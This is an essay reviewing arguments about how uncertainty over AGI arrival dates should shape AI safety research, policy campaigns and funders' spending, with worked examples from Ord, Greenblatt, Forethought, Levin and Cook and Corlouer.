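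By this reasoning, researchers need to know the chance of AGI within 18 months and within five years, and can mostly ignore the median. Two forecasters could share a median of 2038 while one gives a 2% chance of AGI by mid-2028 and the other gives 15%. Only the second forecast is a strong reason to start building and testing existing ideas now.

Wentworth argues that policy has similar limits. A government or a rich donor could try to slow AI by buying up all the chips, but he guesses that manufacturers would increase production within about two years. Buying the chip companies might work for about five years, until new ones entered the market. These plans might make sense if AGI were very close, but they are no reason to care whether it is 30 or 100 years away.

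The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, makes a related argument in *Enough about AI timelines*. If every small change in the forecasts affects a plan, the plan is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place". But forecasts can still affect how people try to get a pause, even if they want one whatever the date. Jurkovic also wants a pause or a sharp slowdown, and thinks it may have to happen within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore recommends lobbying AI companies and the California government, and turning to the federal government only if there is a major incident. With ten years, campaigners could work towards an international treaty instead.

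### Research that AI might finish

Constantin assumed that a research programme is nearly worthless if it misses the deadline. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, because AI might be able to finish an incomplete programme. Once AI systems can do alignment research, people can ask them to complete a theory that humans have started. Without one, people must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on.

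So Nesov thinks it can be reasonable to work on problems that people alone couldn't turn into anything practical for decades. The main examples are decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and pursue goals). This argument is less important for justifying research that may be useful soon anyway, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (keeping an AI safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm).

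Recent results in mathematics give Nesov's argument some support. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but people had already defined exactly what would count as a solution. Few problems in agent foundations are defined that precisely. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview Wiblin recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Ord said that AI hadn't yet shown it could choose the interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. If that is still true, turning vague puzzles into precise questions may be one of the most useful things theorists can do now.

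Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guesses that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on the safety of existing models or on policy. The theories may also be wrong, and giving them to AI could entrench the mistakes. Charbel-Raphaël also suspects motivated reasoning, since theorists would like to believe that their work is still worthwhile.

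The suspicion is fair but doesn't settle the question, and the factor of ten matters less to someone who is unsure about the date. If short timelines have a 50% chance, and the research would keep a tenth of its value in them and all of it otherwise, it keeps 55% of its value in expectation. David Manheim, who agrees with Nesov, thinks people undervalue long-range research because they treat their most likely timeline as certain.

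Someone would also have to let the AI do this work. Commenters on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagreed about who that would be. One expected AI companies to keep most of their computing power for their own projects, in which case theorists would need to convince the companies' leaders that the research matters. Another thought outsiders could use public models, since no company stays ahead for long. But companies might stop selling access to their best models, perhaps because criminals could use them for cyberattacks. And if progress speeds up enough, a company only 90 days ahead could have a lead as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came out four years apart.

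Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, notes that AI companies plan to use AI for safety research, but that none has committed to devoting a specific share of its AI labour to it.

The AI might also be untrustworthy, so one commenter would prioritise methods of checking whether an approach works before handing it over. Another would leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. A third compares this to ageing research, where people can usefully start collecting decades of data now even if AI will do the analysis. These suggestions strengthen the case for long-range research, but they also narrow it to work that an AI could pick up and people could check.

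### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that people should plan for the full range of timelines instead of trying to decide whether short or long ones are right. One reason is that well-informed people still disagree by decades. They include economists and psychologists as well as AI researchers, so nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence. If two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. For example, if one expert gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years and another gives 10%, someone who can't tell which is better informed should say about 35%.

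Ord's other reason is that many experts have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach.

This argument is weaker if some experts understand the evidence better than others. Greenblatt says that accounting for other people's views makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but makes little difference to his conclusions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin also questioned how much the wide ranges mean. The AI Futures Project has spent more time modelling fast scenarios than slow ones, so its probabilities for late dates may be less carefully considered. A late date could also mean that AGI is technically difficult or that a war has destroyed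 civilisation, and people would prepare for these very differently.

Some of the disagreement is about what to forecast. Ord thinks most planners need to know when transformative AI *will* exist, not when it *could*. If AI companies could build it in 2029 but governments stop them until 2035, safety researchers get six more years. Wiblin replied that the earlier date matters too, because governments have to be ready by then to decide whether to stop the companies. Jurkovic's date of early 2028 assumes nobody slows AI down, so part of the gap between it and Ord's 2038 may be about politics rather than technology.

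### What broad timelines imply for plans

Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts disagree will choose whichever date is most convenient, or wait until the answer is clearer. He compares the minister's position to that of a town near a volcano that some experts think could erupt within a year and others think will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

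The world will be least prepared if AI comes early, so Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to give short timelines more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI risk do this, and may even do it too much. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay disagrees. This person has seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon, and wants more people to work on delaying AI.

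If transformative AI comes in 2035, it will arrive in a very different world. The US will be two presidential terms further on. Its export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build up its own chip industry. Today's leading AI companies may have failed, and high unemployment could have made strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on the details of today's politics, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge or to make claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years.

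Longer timelines also give projects time to grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate more to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first heard about AI governance ten years ago, he had to ask what it meant, and hundreds of people now work on it.

Ord once thought there wasn't time to write another book, but he has changed his mind. He gives only a 20% chance that transformative AI will come within the five years a book needs, so the risk reduces the book's expected value by 20%. If a long project would do ten times as much good as the best short one, a 20% loss is not a good reason to drop it.

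Ord doesn't think long projects are always the better choice. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person makes more difference today. Sometimes that benefit matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He wants the field to include both short and long projects.

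### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with much of the Forethought essay, but commented that most people, or at least most of the talent in the field, should still focus on short timelines. He thinks effort has more leverage if AI comes soon, for four reasons:

- Few people are working on the problem now, so each of them matters more.
- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, which makes it easier to design work that fits the situation.
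- Short timelines are more dangerous, and Greenblatt thinks most work on AI risk does more good when the danger is greater.
- People think more concretely about the near future, which probably helps them avoid some biases.

Ord's description of 2035 supports the point about design, because nobody can tailor a plan to companies and governments they can't predict. The point about danger is less certain, because extra effort would be wasted if the risk were too high to reduce. Greenblatt says his view depends on how large he thinks the risk is.

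He also considers short timelines quite likely. In March 2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Ord's five-year figure is much lower, at about 20%, but it is for a more demanding milestone.

Greenblatt's last reason is that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. This is probably true of much technical research, though Paleka's objection about new designs applies. It is less true of politics, where an alliance with today's leaders or an alarming prediction for 2028 could do harm if AI doesn't come until 2040.

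The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that work to make the future as good as possible, beyond just avoiding catastrophe, may have more leverage if timelines are long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly suggests that such work probably does the most good if AI is more than ten years away.

When Wiblin read the comment to him, Ord agreed with nearly all of it and admitted that he might have focused too much on the risk of finishing late. But he said the reasons don't apply equally to everyone. He thinks someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior AI policy job in government by 2035 should probably pursue it. He also thinks it would be a mistake for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to drop his attempt to develop a fundamentally different approach to alignment.

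Ord and Greenblatt can both be right if most people should focus on short timelines and a minority have unusually good long-term opportunities. The size of that minority remains in dispute.

### Feeling like a chump

Ord suspects that people avoid long projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if they failed. He would feel terrible if he spent three and a half years on a book and transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it. He says in the 80,000 Hours interview that people should compare how much good each plan would do on average, and that no textbook on rationality tells them to choose whichever plan is least likely to make them "feel like a chump".

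Suppose a short project is sure to do 1 unit of good, while a book would do 10 units if finished before AI arrives and none otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, the book does 8 units of good on average. Even someone who wanted to minimise their largest possible regret should write the book. They would lose 1 unit by writing it if AI arrived first, but 9 units by choosing the short project if it didn't. The smaller loss may feel worse because an unfinished manuscript is a more visible failure than a book that was never started.

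Ord was also frustrated by blanket advice to work only on things that would pay off within a year. Wiblin said he hadn't heard anyone go quite that far. Four months later, Jurkovic came close, advising most nontechnical people in AI safety to switch to work that could bring about a slowdown or pause within 6 to 12 months.

If Jurkovic's date is right, far more than 20% of five-year projects will finish too late. But Jurkovic forecasts that date assuming no slowdown, and the recommended work is meant to cause one. If the work succeeds, AI will come later than forecast, and some of the slower projects will finish in time. Those projects might also help a slowdown last. Ord thinks governments would have a better reason to delay superintelligence if researchers like Bengio could show them a credible way to build it safely later, and those researchers would need to have started years earlier.

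## Calculations that weigh each scenario by probability and leverage

A simple rule can put numbers on the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt. The value of work aimed at a scenario is

probability of the scenario × leverage (the good the work does there).

For example, someone might give a 20% chance to AI arriving before 2031 and a 60% chance to it arriving in the following fifteen years. If a year of their work would do four times as much good in the early scenario, that scenario scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the later one scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. They should aim at the early scenario even though they think it is only a third as likely. If their work would do only twice as much good there, the early scenario scores 0.4 and they should aim at the later one.

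Most work does some good in several scenarios, so a full calculation adds up the products of probability and leverage across scenarios. If work aimed at the early scenario kept half its usefulness in the later one, it would score 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid much more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

### Forethought's three scenarios

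Forethought's January 2026 note, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, tries to estimate part of the leverage. It compares three dates by which AI research might be fully automated:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's top US companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
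| Progress after automation | Very fast, driven by better software | Slower | Slower still |
| The rest of society | Much as it is today | Has had a decade to get used to AI | Has used AI throughout the economy for years |

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish between reducing the risk that AI takes over and improving the future if it doesn't, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI. If S is the chance of avoiding takeover and V is the value of the future without one, the expected value of the future is S × V. Reducing the risk adds (increase in S) × V, and improving the future adds S × (increase in V).

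So the value of preventing takeover depends on how well everything else goes. To estimate V, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires four things to go right over roughly the next century:

- Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage.
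- Enough people have values that would lead somewhere very good after careful reflection.
- Those people do reflect well, and manage to strike bargains with people whose values differ.

Each author estimated the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones had gone well:

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
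| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future (V) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

If AI research is automated by 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over other countries, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gains one. China has a 10% chance of such an advantage, and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gains one. The combined risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50% = 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table's top row. For 2045, the risk of a US coup is lower, at 7%, but China's chance of a decisive advantage is higher, at 50%.

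Taylor and MacAskill both find that the future is most valuable if automation comes around 2035. Its value in the 2035 scenario is 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times its value in the 2027 scenario for Taylor, and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 times for MacAskill. If someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

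These break-even figures leave out the probability of each scenario. If someone thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the figures double to about 2.6 and 3.1.

Taylor's total for 2045 is slightly wrong because the four percentages multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from a factor of 1.93 to about 1.75 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### How firm the ranking is

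MacAskill's totals are far lower than Taylor's, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. The difference hardly affects the choice between dates, because pessimism that applies equally to every date cancels out of the ratios.

The comparison between dates depends on how much each row changes from one date to another. The note gives concentration of power as the main reason that short timelines lead to a worse future, but its row raises the value of 2035 over 2027 by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. The rows on values and reflection together raise it by 25% and 47%. This is partly because the values row also covers milder concentration, such as 100 people holding most of the power. But Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. If Taylor's figures for 2035 in those two rows were 57%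 and 48%, instead of 65% and 55%, the advantage over 2027 would disappear.

Taylor and MacAskill say much the same. They had expected longer timelines to look better until they considered China's growing influence. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They consider their main contribution to be the reminder that the calculation should include V.

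### Forethought's advice to researchers and funders

The table doesn't show how much anyone could reduce the risk of takeover, so the advice depends on a less formal argument. If automation comes late, the people who worry about AI risk will have more resources. The effective altruism community, which includes many of them, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other institutions will probably also be spending more by then, and there may be less risk left to remove.

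Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers should focus on the early part of a range from two to ten years, and funders on dates closer to 2035. Experienced people can start today, and may well be able to reduce the risk more than 1.5 times as much if AI comes soon as if it comes later. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because new projects need time to grow and new researchers need training. With more time, they might also be able to fund research by large numbers of AI systems that are as capable as people and still under control.

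Work on improving the future probably has more leverage if timelines are long, because the improvements matter only if AI doesn't take over. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in an early scenario and 90% in a late one, the same improvement is worth 1.5 times as much in the late one. But Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether people could achieve the same improvement in both. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but they might have lost their connections to whoever is building AI. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have much less access to a government project, especially a Chinese one.

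### A master's degree, before and after leverage

Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies the rule to the decision whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. In the example, the degree makes the student 40% more effective in each year from 2029 through 2036 and makes no difference after that.

Starting work now and studying first have equal impact if transformative AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033. Starting now gives seven years of impact, and studying first gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven.

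Levin thinks a median is the wrong input, and that even a full distribution of arrival dates isn't quite right. People will make important decisions about AI both before and after it arrives, so the question should be when they will make those decisions. Levin takes rough weights from a conversation with Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036, leaving 45% for 2029–2036. Studying for a degree forfeits the 15% but makes work in 2029–2036 40% more valuable. That gain is worth 0.4 × 45 = 18 points, which is more than the 15 points lost, so the calculation favors the degree.

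Levin then accounts for leverage by assuming that work does three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. This assumption is based partly on the reasons Greenblatt gave in reply to Ord.

| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Share after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
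| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The student would now lose 44 by doing the degree and gain only 0.4 × (24 + 19) ≈ 17, so they should start work immediately. Levin compares this to reaching a fire at once with a weaker hose.

The conclusion depends on the multiplier of three, and little evidence supports that number. Levin took it from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and the survey had asked a slightly different question. Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", but thinks they are about as likely to be too low as too high.

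We can find the multiplier at which the advice changes. If L is the leverage before 2029 relative to 2029–2036, the degree breaks even when

15 × L = 0.4 × (25 + 20), so L = 1.2.

The student should take the degree only if leverage before 2029 is less than 1.2 times what it will be afterwards. The threshold moves with the other assumptions:

| Change to Levin's example | The degree pays if L is below |
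|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| The degree adds 20% instead of 40% | 0.6 |
| The degree adds 100% | 3.0 |
| The student keeps doing half as much work while studying | 2.4 |
| 10% of the importance falls before 2029, and 50% in 2029–2036 | 2.0 |
| The 40% gain continues after 2036 | 1.6 |

So if L is three, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even. But if L is only two, a student who can keep working half-time should enrol.

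The weights and the multipliers also need to measure different things. If Greenblatt gave less weight to some decisions because few people will be able to influence them, multiplying by leverage counts that consideration twice.

Levin isn't arguing that nobody should take a master's, and thinks the AI safety field's current balance is probably not far from the shares in the table. A degree also suits an uncertain student better than much long-range research does, because it doesn't require guessing what AI will look like later.

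### How to divide effort among scenarios

The student has to choose one option, but a field or a large funder can support several. How it should divide its effort among them depends on how quickly the returns to each one diminish.

Let w be a scenario's probability times its leverage, and x the share of effort aimed at it. If returns are linear, the total value is the sum of w × x over all scenarios. Each unit of effort then does the most good when aimed at the scenario with the largest w, so all effort should go there. With the weights from Levin's example, the field would ignore every scenario after 2028.

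With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. The total value is the sum of w × ln(x), and a little more effort on one scenario adds w / x. If w / x is larger for one scenario than for another, the field can do better by moving effort towards it. The best split is the one where no such move helps, which means that w / x is the same for every scenario:

x = w / (sum of all the w's).

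Each scenario's share is then proportional to w, its probability times its leverage. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, and by the same argument the shares are proportional to w².

| Returns to effort | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Square root | 63% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Linear | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact split matters less than it appears from the table. If returns follow a square root, the field loses only about 2% of the achievable value by using the logarithmic split, compared with 9% by splitting equally and 21% by putting everything into the period before 2029. This supports Ord's view that the field should hold a portfolio, but only if returns diminish.

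When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the effort needed to solve it could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that the chance of solving such a problem should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. For example, if a problem is equally likely to need 1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, each tenfold increase in effort within that range adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success.

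The same pattern seems to hold for whole fields with many separate problems, as Cotton-Barratt explains in an essay on the "law of logarithmic returns". As the law predicts, the number of new drugs approved in the US has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially. But the law should fail early and late in a field's life. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields and square-root growth in young ones. If AI safety still counts as young, the square-root row may be closer to the truth.

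In the logarithmic case, the leverage reflected in w should be the good done by increasing effort by a given percentage. Levin's multipliers partly reflect neglect, which the logarithm already accounts for, because the marginal value of effort, w / x, is large when x is small. Treating 44% as the best share for work on the period before 2029 would therefore count neglect twice and give that period too large a share.

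The best choice for a person joining the field depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose that the right split is 44/24/19/13 and that 100 people currently divide 52/24/16/8. The next person should work on the scenario after 2036 because, although it has the smallest weight, it has the most weight per person (13/8, against 44/52 for the period before 2029). Delaney suggests finding out how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. People need this information to work out where they would help most.

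### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns to compare safety work for AI that comes "soon" (within 20 years) with work for AI that comes "later" (in 20 to 70 years). The direct model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do. The value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused work is then the product of three ratios:

- the probability of AI coming soon, divided by the probability of it coming later
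- how relevant today's work would be if AI came soon, divided by how relevant it would be later
- the total resources the later problem will eventually receive, divided by the total for the soon problem

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work would do about three times as much good if it was aimed at AI coming soon, although people thought that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. The main reason was that the later problem would receive ten times as much work.

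The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the solution is needed, so future resources don't affect the result. The calculation multiplies the ratio of probabilities by a ratio for the work already done on each problem. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later-focused work is about 1.5 times as valuable.

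Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of research had similar value, and that people should probably do somewhat more work on AI coming soon.

The estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. The direct model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with their highest. The ratio of probabilities has also changed since 2015. If AI is now as likely to come within 20 years as in the 50 years after that, and nothing else has changed, the models give ratios of 15 and 3, which both favour the soon scenario.

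Uncertainty about how neglected a problem will be also favours working on it. Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra work depends on the average of 1 / resources, which is higher than 1 / average resources when resources are uncertain. If a problem is equally likely to receive 10 or 1,000 units of work, an extra unit is worth about 25 times as much as it would be if the problem were certain to receive the average of 505, because the extra unit does so much good if the problem receives only 10.

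### How fast to spend money

Funders face a different question, because they can invest what they don't spend. Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a simple model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The donors don't know when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have funded enough research; otherwise, they can enjoy whatever money is left.

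| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In the model, shorter timelines lead to faster spending, but never more than 5% a year. That result depends on donors valuing the money they have left over. In an earlier draft of the model, donors cared only about preventing extinction and spent far more each decade, sometimes everything they had.

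Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached higher rates with a more elaborate model. It has one funder, who starts with $4 billion and spends it on two things. Research means technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models, and influence means some control over how companies develop AGI. If M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, and the funder spends a on research and b on influence each year, their best guesses give these yearly changes:

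change in M = interest − a − b

change in R = a^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The exponents make returns diminish, so doubling research spending produces only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as much progress. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date, and influence loses about half its value every 2.8 years. The factor c falls over time because influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

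Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses a schedule that maximises the sum, over all future years, of

probability that AGI arrives that year × chance of success if it does,

with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. This is the rule from the start of the section, except that the funder's own earlier choices determine how well each scenario goes.

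Cook and Corlouer solved the model for different timelines and levels of difficulty. "Hard" means a 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "easy" means 25%. The approximate best spending rates for 2022–2030 were:

| | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. The best schedule beat a constant 4% by 12% to 39% if the median was 2030, but by at most 12% if it was 2050.

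The bottom row changes most because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, the world starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparation achieves almost nothing. A funder with plenty of time should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part, while one with little time has to try immediately. An S-curve can also undermine the case for a portfolio. If two scenarios each need $10 billion before anything improves, a funder with $10 billion should choose one.

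Cook and Corlouer also asked when someone should bet against their own timeline. In their model, a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely give up on early scenarios as hopeless and save for late ones. Doing so makes sense only if the chance of success is low now but could rise steeply within a few decades, other risks are small, and influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should sometimes spend heavily now, if research can't replace influence and influence is about to become expensive.

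If the funder learned that AGI was a year away and could spend 20% of its remaining money in that time, the expected result would be 56% better than with no warning. Surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also makes it best to spend more before one arrives.

Cook and Corlouer consider the lack of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Spending also can't delay AGI in the model, so the model can't assess the kind of work Jurkovic recommends. Cook reports thinking about each of the roughly 40 inputs for "at least five minutes", and sometimes only that long. For one input, they counted $32.3 billion as belonging to the effective altruism community, but more than half of it was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

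A later version of the model allows for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, including the chance that investments lose money. In that version, the best constant spending rate is 4% to 6% a year, which is close to Dickens's highest figure. If the rate can change once, the best schedule is about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The claim that funders were spending too slowly in 2022 is therefore more robust than any of the rates in the table.

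### Timing within a takeoff

The same question arises over months instead of decades once AI starts to automate its own development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. At full speed, the company devotes 50% to capability, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months.

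Gan finds that when the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, the company should give safety more computing power relative to customers early on. Safety knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, and customers lose less at the beginning, when the models are weaker. This policy reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

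Some earlier economic models found that society should spend more on safety later, as it gets richer. Gan gets the opposite result because of three assumptions: customers' loss of services is equally bad whenever it happens, the danger ends with the takeoff, and progress on safety depends on the share of computing power it receives rather than the amount. The percentages describe an invented scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk.

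### Checking the calculations against Delaney's list

Delaney lists four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones, and the list is useful for checking whether a calculation leaves out any factors.

| Consideration | Favours | Where the calculations include it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect: few people will have worked on the problem | Short | Levin, Cotton-Barratt |
| Predictability: we know more about the near future | Short | Levin, Cotton-Barratt |
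| Firefighting: if risk is low overall, most of it comes from unusually early AI | Short | Forethought, but only in words |
| Option value: switching from short to long is easier than the reverse | Short | Nowhere |
| Career capital: young people will be more senior later | Long | Levin's 40% gain |
| Serial work: some projects can't be hurried | Long | Forethought, but only in words |
| Politics: a later US government may be more willing to regulate | Long | Nowhere |
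| Playing to your outs: if early AI is almost hopeless, prepare for the cases that can be won | Long | Cook and Corlouer's S-curve |
| Flourishing: the best futures may need more time | Long | Forethought's table |

Option value can change which work is better to start with. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of coming early and a 70% chance of coming late, with equal leverage in both cases. Under the basic rule, late-focused work is better, by 0.7 to 0.3. But someone who starts with early-focused work can switch if AI doesn't come early. If they then achieve 80% of what they would have achieved by preparing for late AI all along, their plan is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is more than 0.7. If they achieve only 50%, it is worth 0.65, which is less. The break-even point is 57%. People who switch to serial work will achieve a low percentage, because nobody can build an international movement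 or train a generation of students in the last two years.

Firefighting and playing to your outs both follow from an S-shaped curve. On the curve that Cook and Corlouer use, an extra unit of preparation helps in proportion to Q × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success, so it helps most when Q is 50%. Someone who thinks the chance of success is 50% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late has about five times as much leverage in the early scenario (0.25 against 0.0475). For someone who thinks the chances are 5% and 50%, the late scenario has about five times as much. So two people with the same timelines can reasonably choose opposite plans because they disagree about the danger.

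Delaney thinks the reasons to favour shorter timelines are slightly stronger and suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. This rule leads to very different plans depending on the forecast. Greenblatt's forecasts, as Levin reports them, put the 30% point for automated AI research in about early 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the 30% point for AGI in the mid-2040s.

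Leverage also differs from person to person. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the dates. A reader of the post proposed a table giving specific projects a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage under each timeline. A project that rated highly under every timeline would be a good choice for someone who had no idea which one to believe.

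## Conditional forecasts and plans written for a stated scenario

Delaney's reader wanted a table that rated projects under each timeline. Anyone using such a table would also want to learn as early as possible which timeline they were in, and conditional forecasts can help with this.

### How far an answer should move a belief

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. They also give a 30% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI will complete month-long projects inside ordinary companies without help. If it does, they will raise their forecast for AGI to 70%. These numbers already determine what they should say if it doesn't, because the two possibilities have to average out to 40%:

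(40% − 0.3 × 70%) / 0.7 = 27%.

So the forecast will either rise by 30 points or fall by 13.

The Forecasting Research Institute rates a question by how much its answer would improve the forecaster's expected logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance expects to score −0.67. Once they know about the projects, they will expect −0.61 if they move to 70% or −0.58 if they move to 27%, which averages −0.59. If an oracle told them whether AGI would arrive by 2035, they could score 0, the best possible. The question about the projects therefore gives 0.08 / 0.67, or about 12%, of the improvement the oracle would give.

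The table compares it with two other signs.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | AGI by 2035 if it happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long projects alone | 30% | 70% | 27% | 12% |
| A leading company replaces all its researchers with AI | 1% | 95% | 39% | 1% |
| AI companies' revenue keeps growing | 95% | 41% | 21% | 0.6% |

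The second event would be a much bigger shock than the first, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster should expect to learn little by asking about it. The third is nearly certain, so they will probably learn nothing new by asking about it.

### Looking for better questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried out the institute's idea of conditional trees in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. The interviews covered the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. Interviewers asked for events before then that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise that chance. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the best questions.

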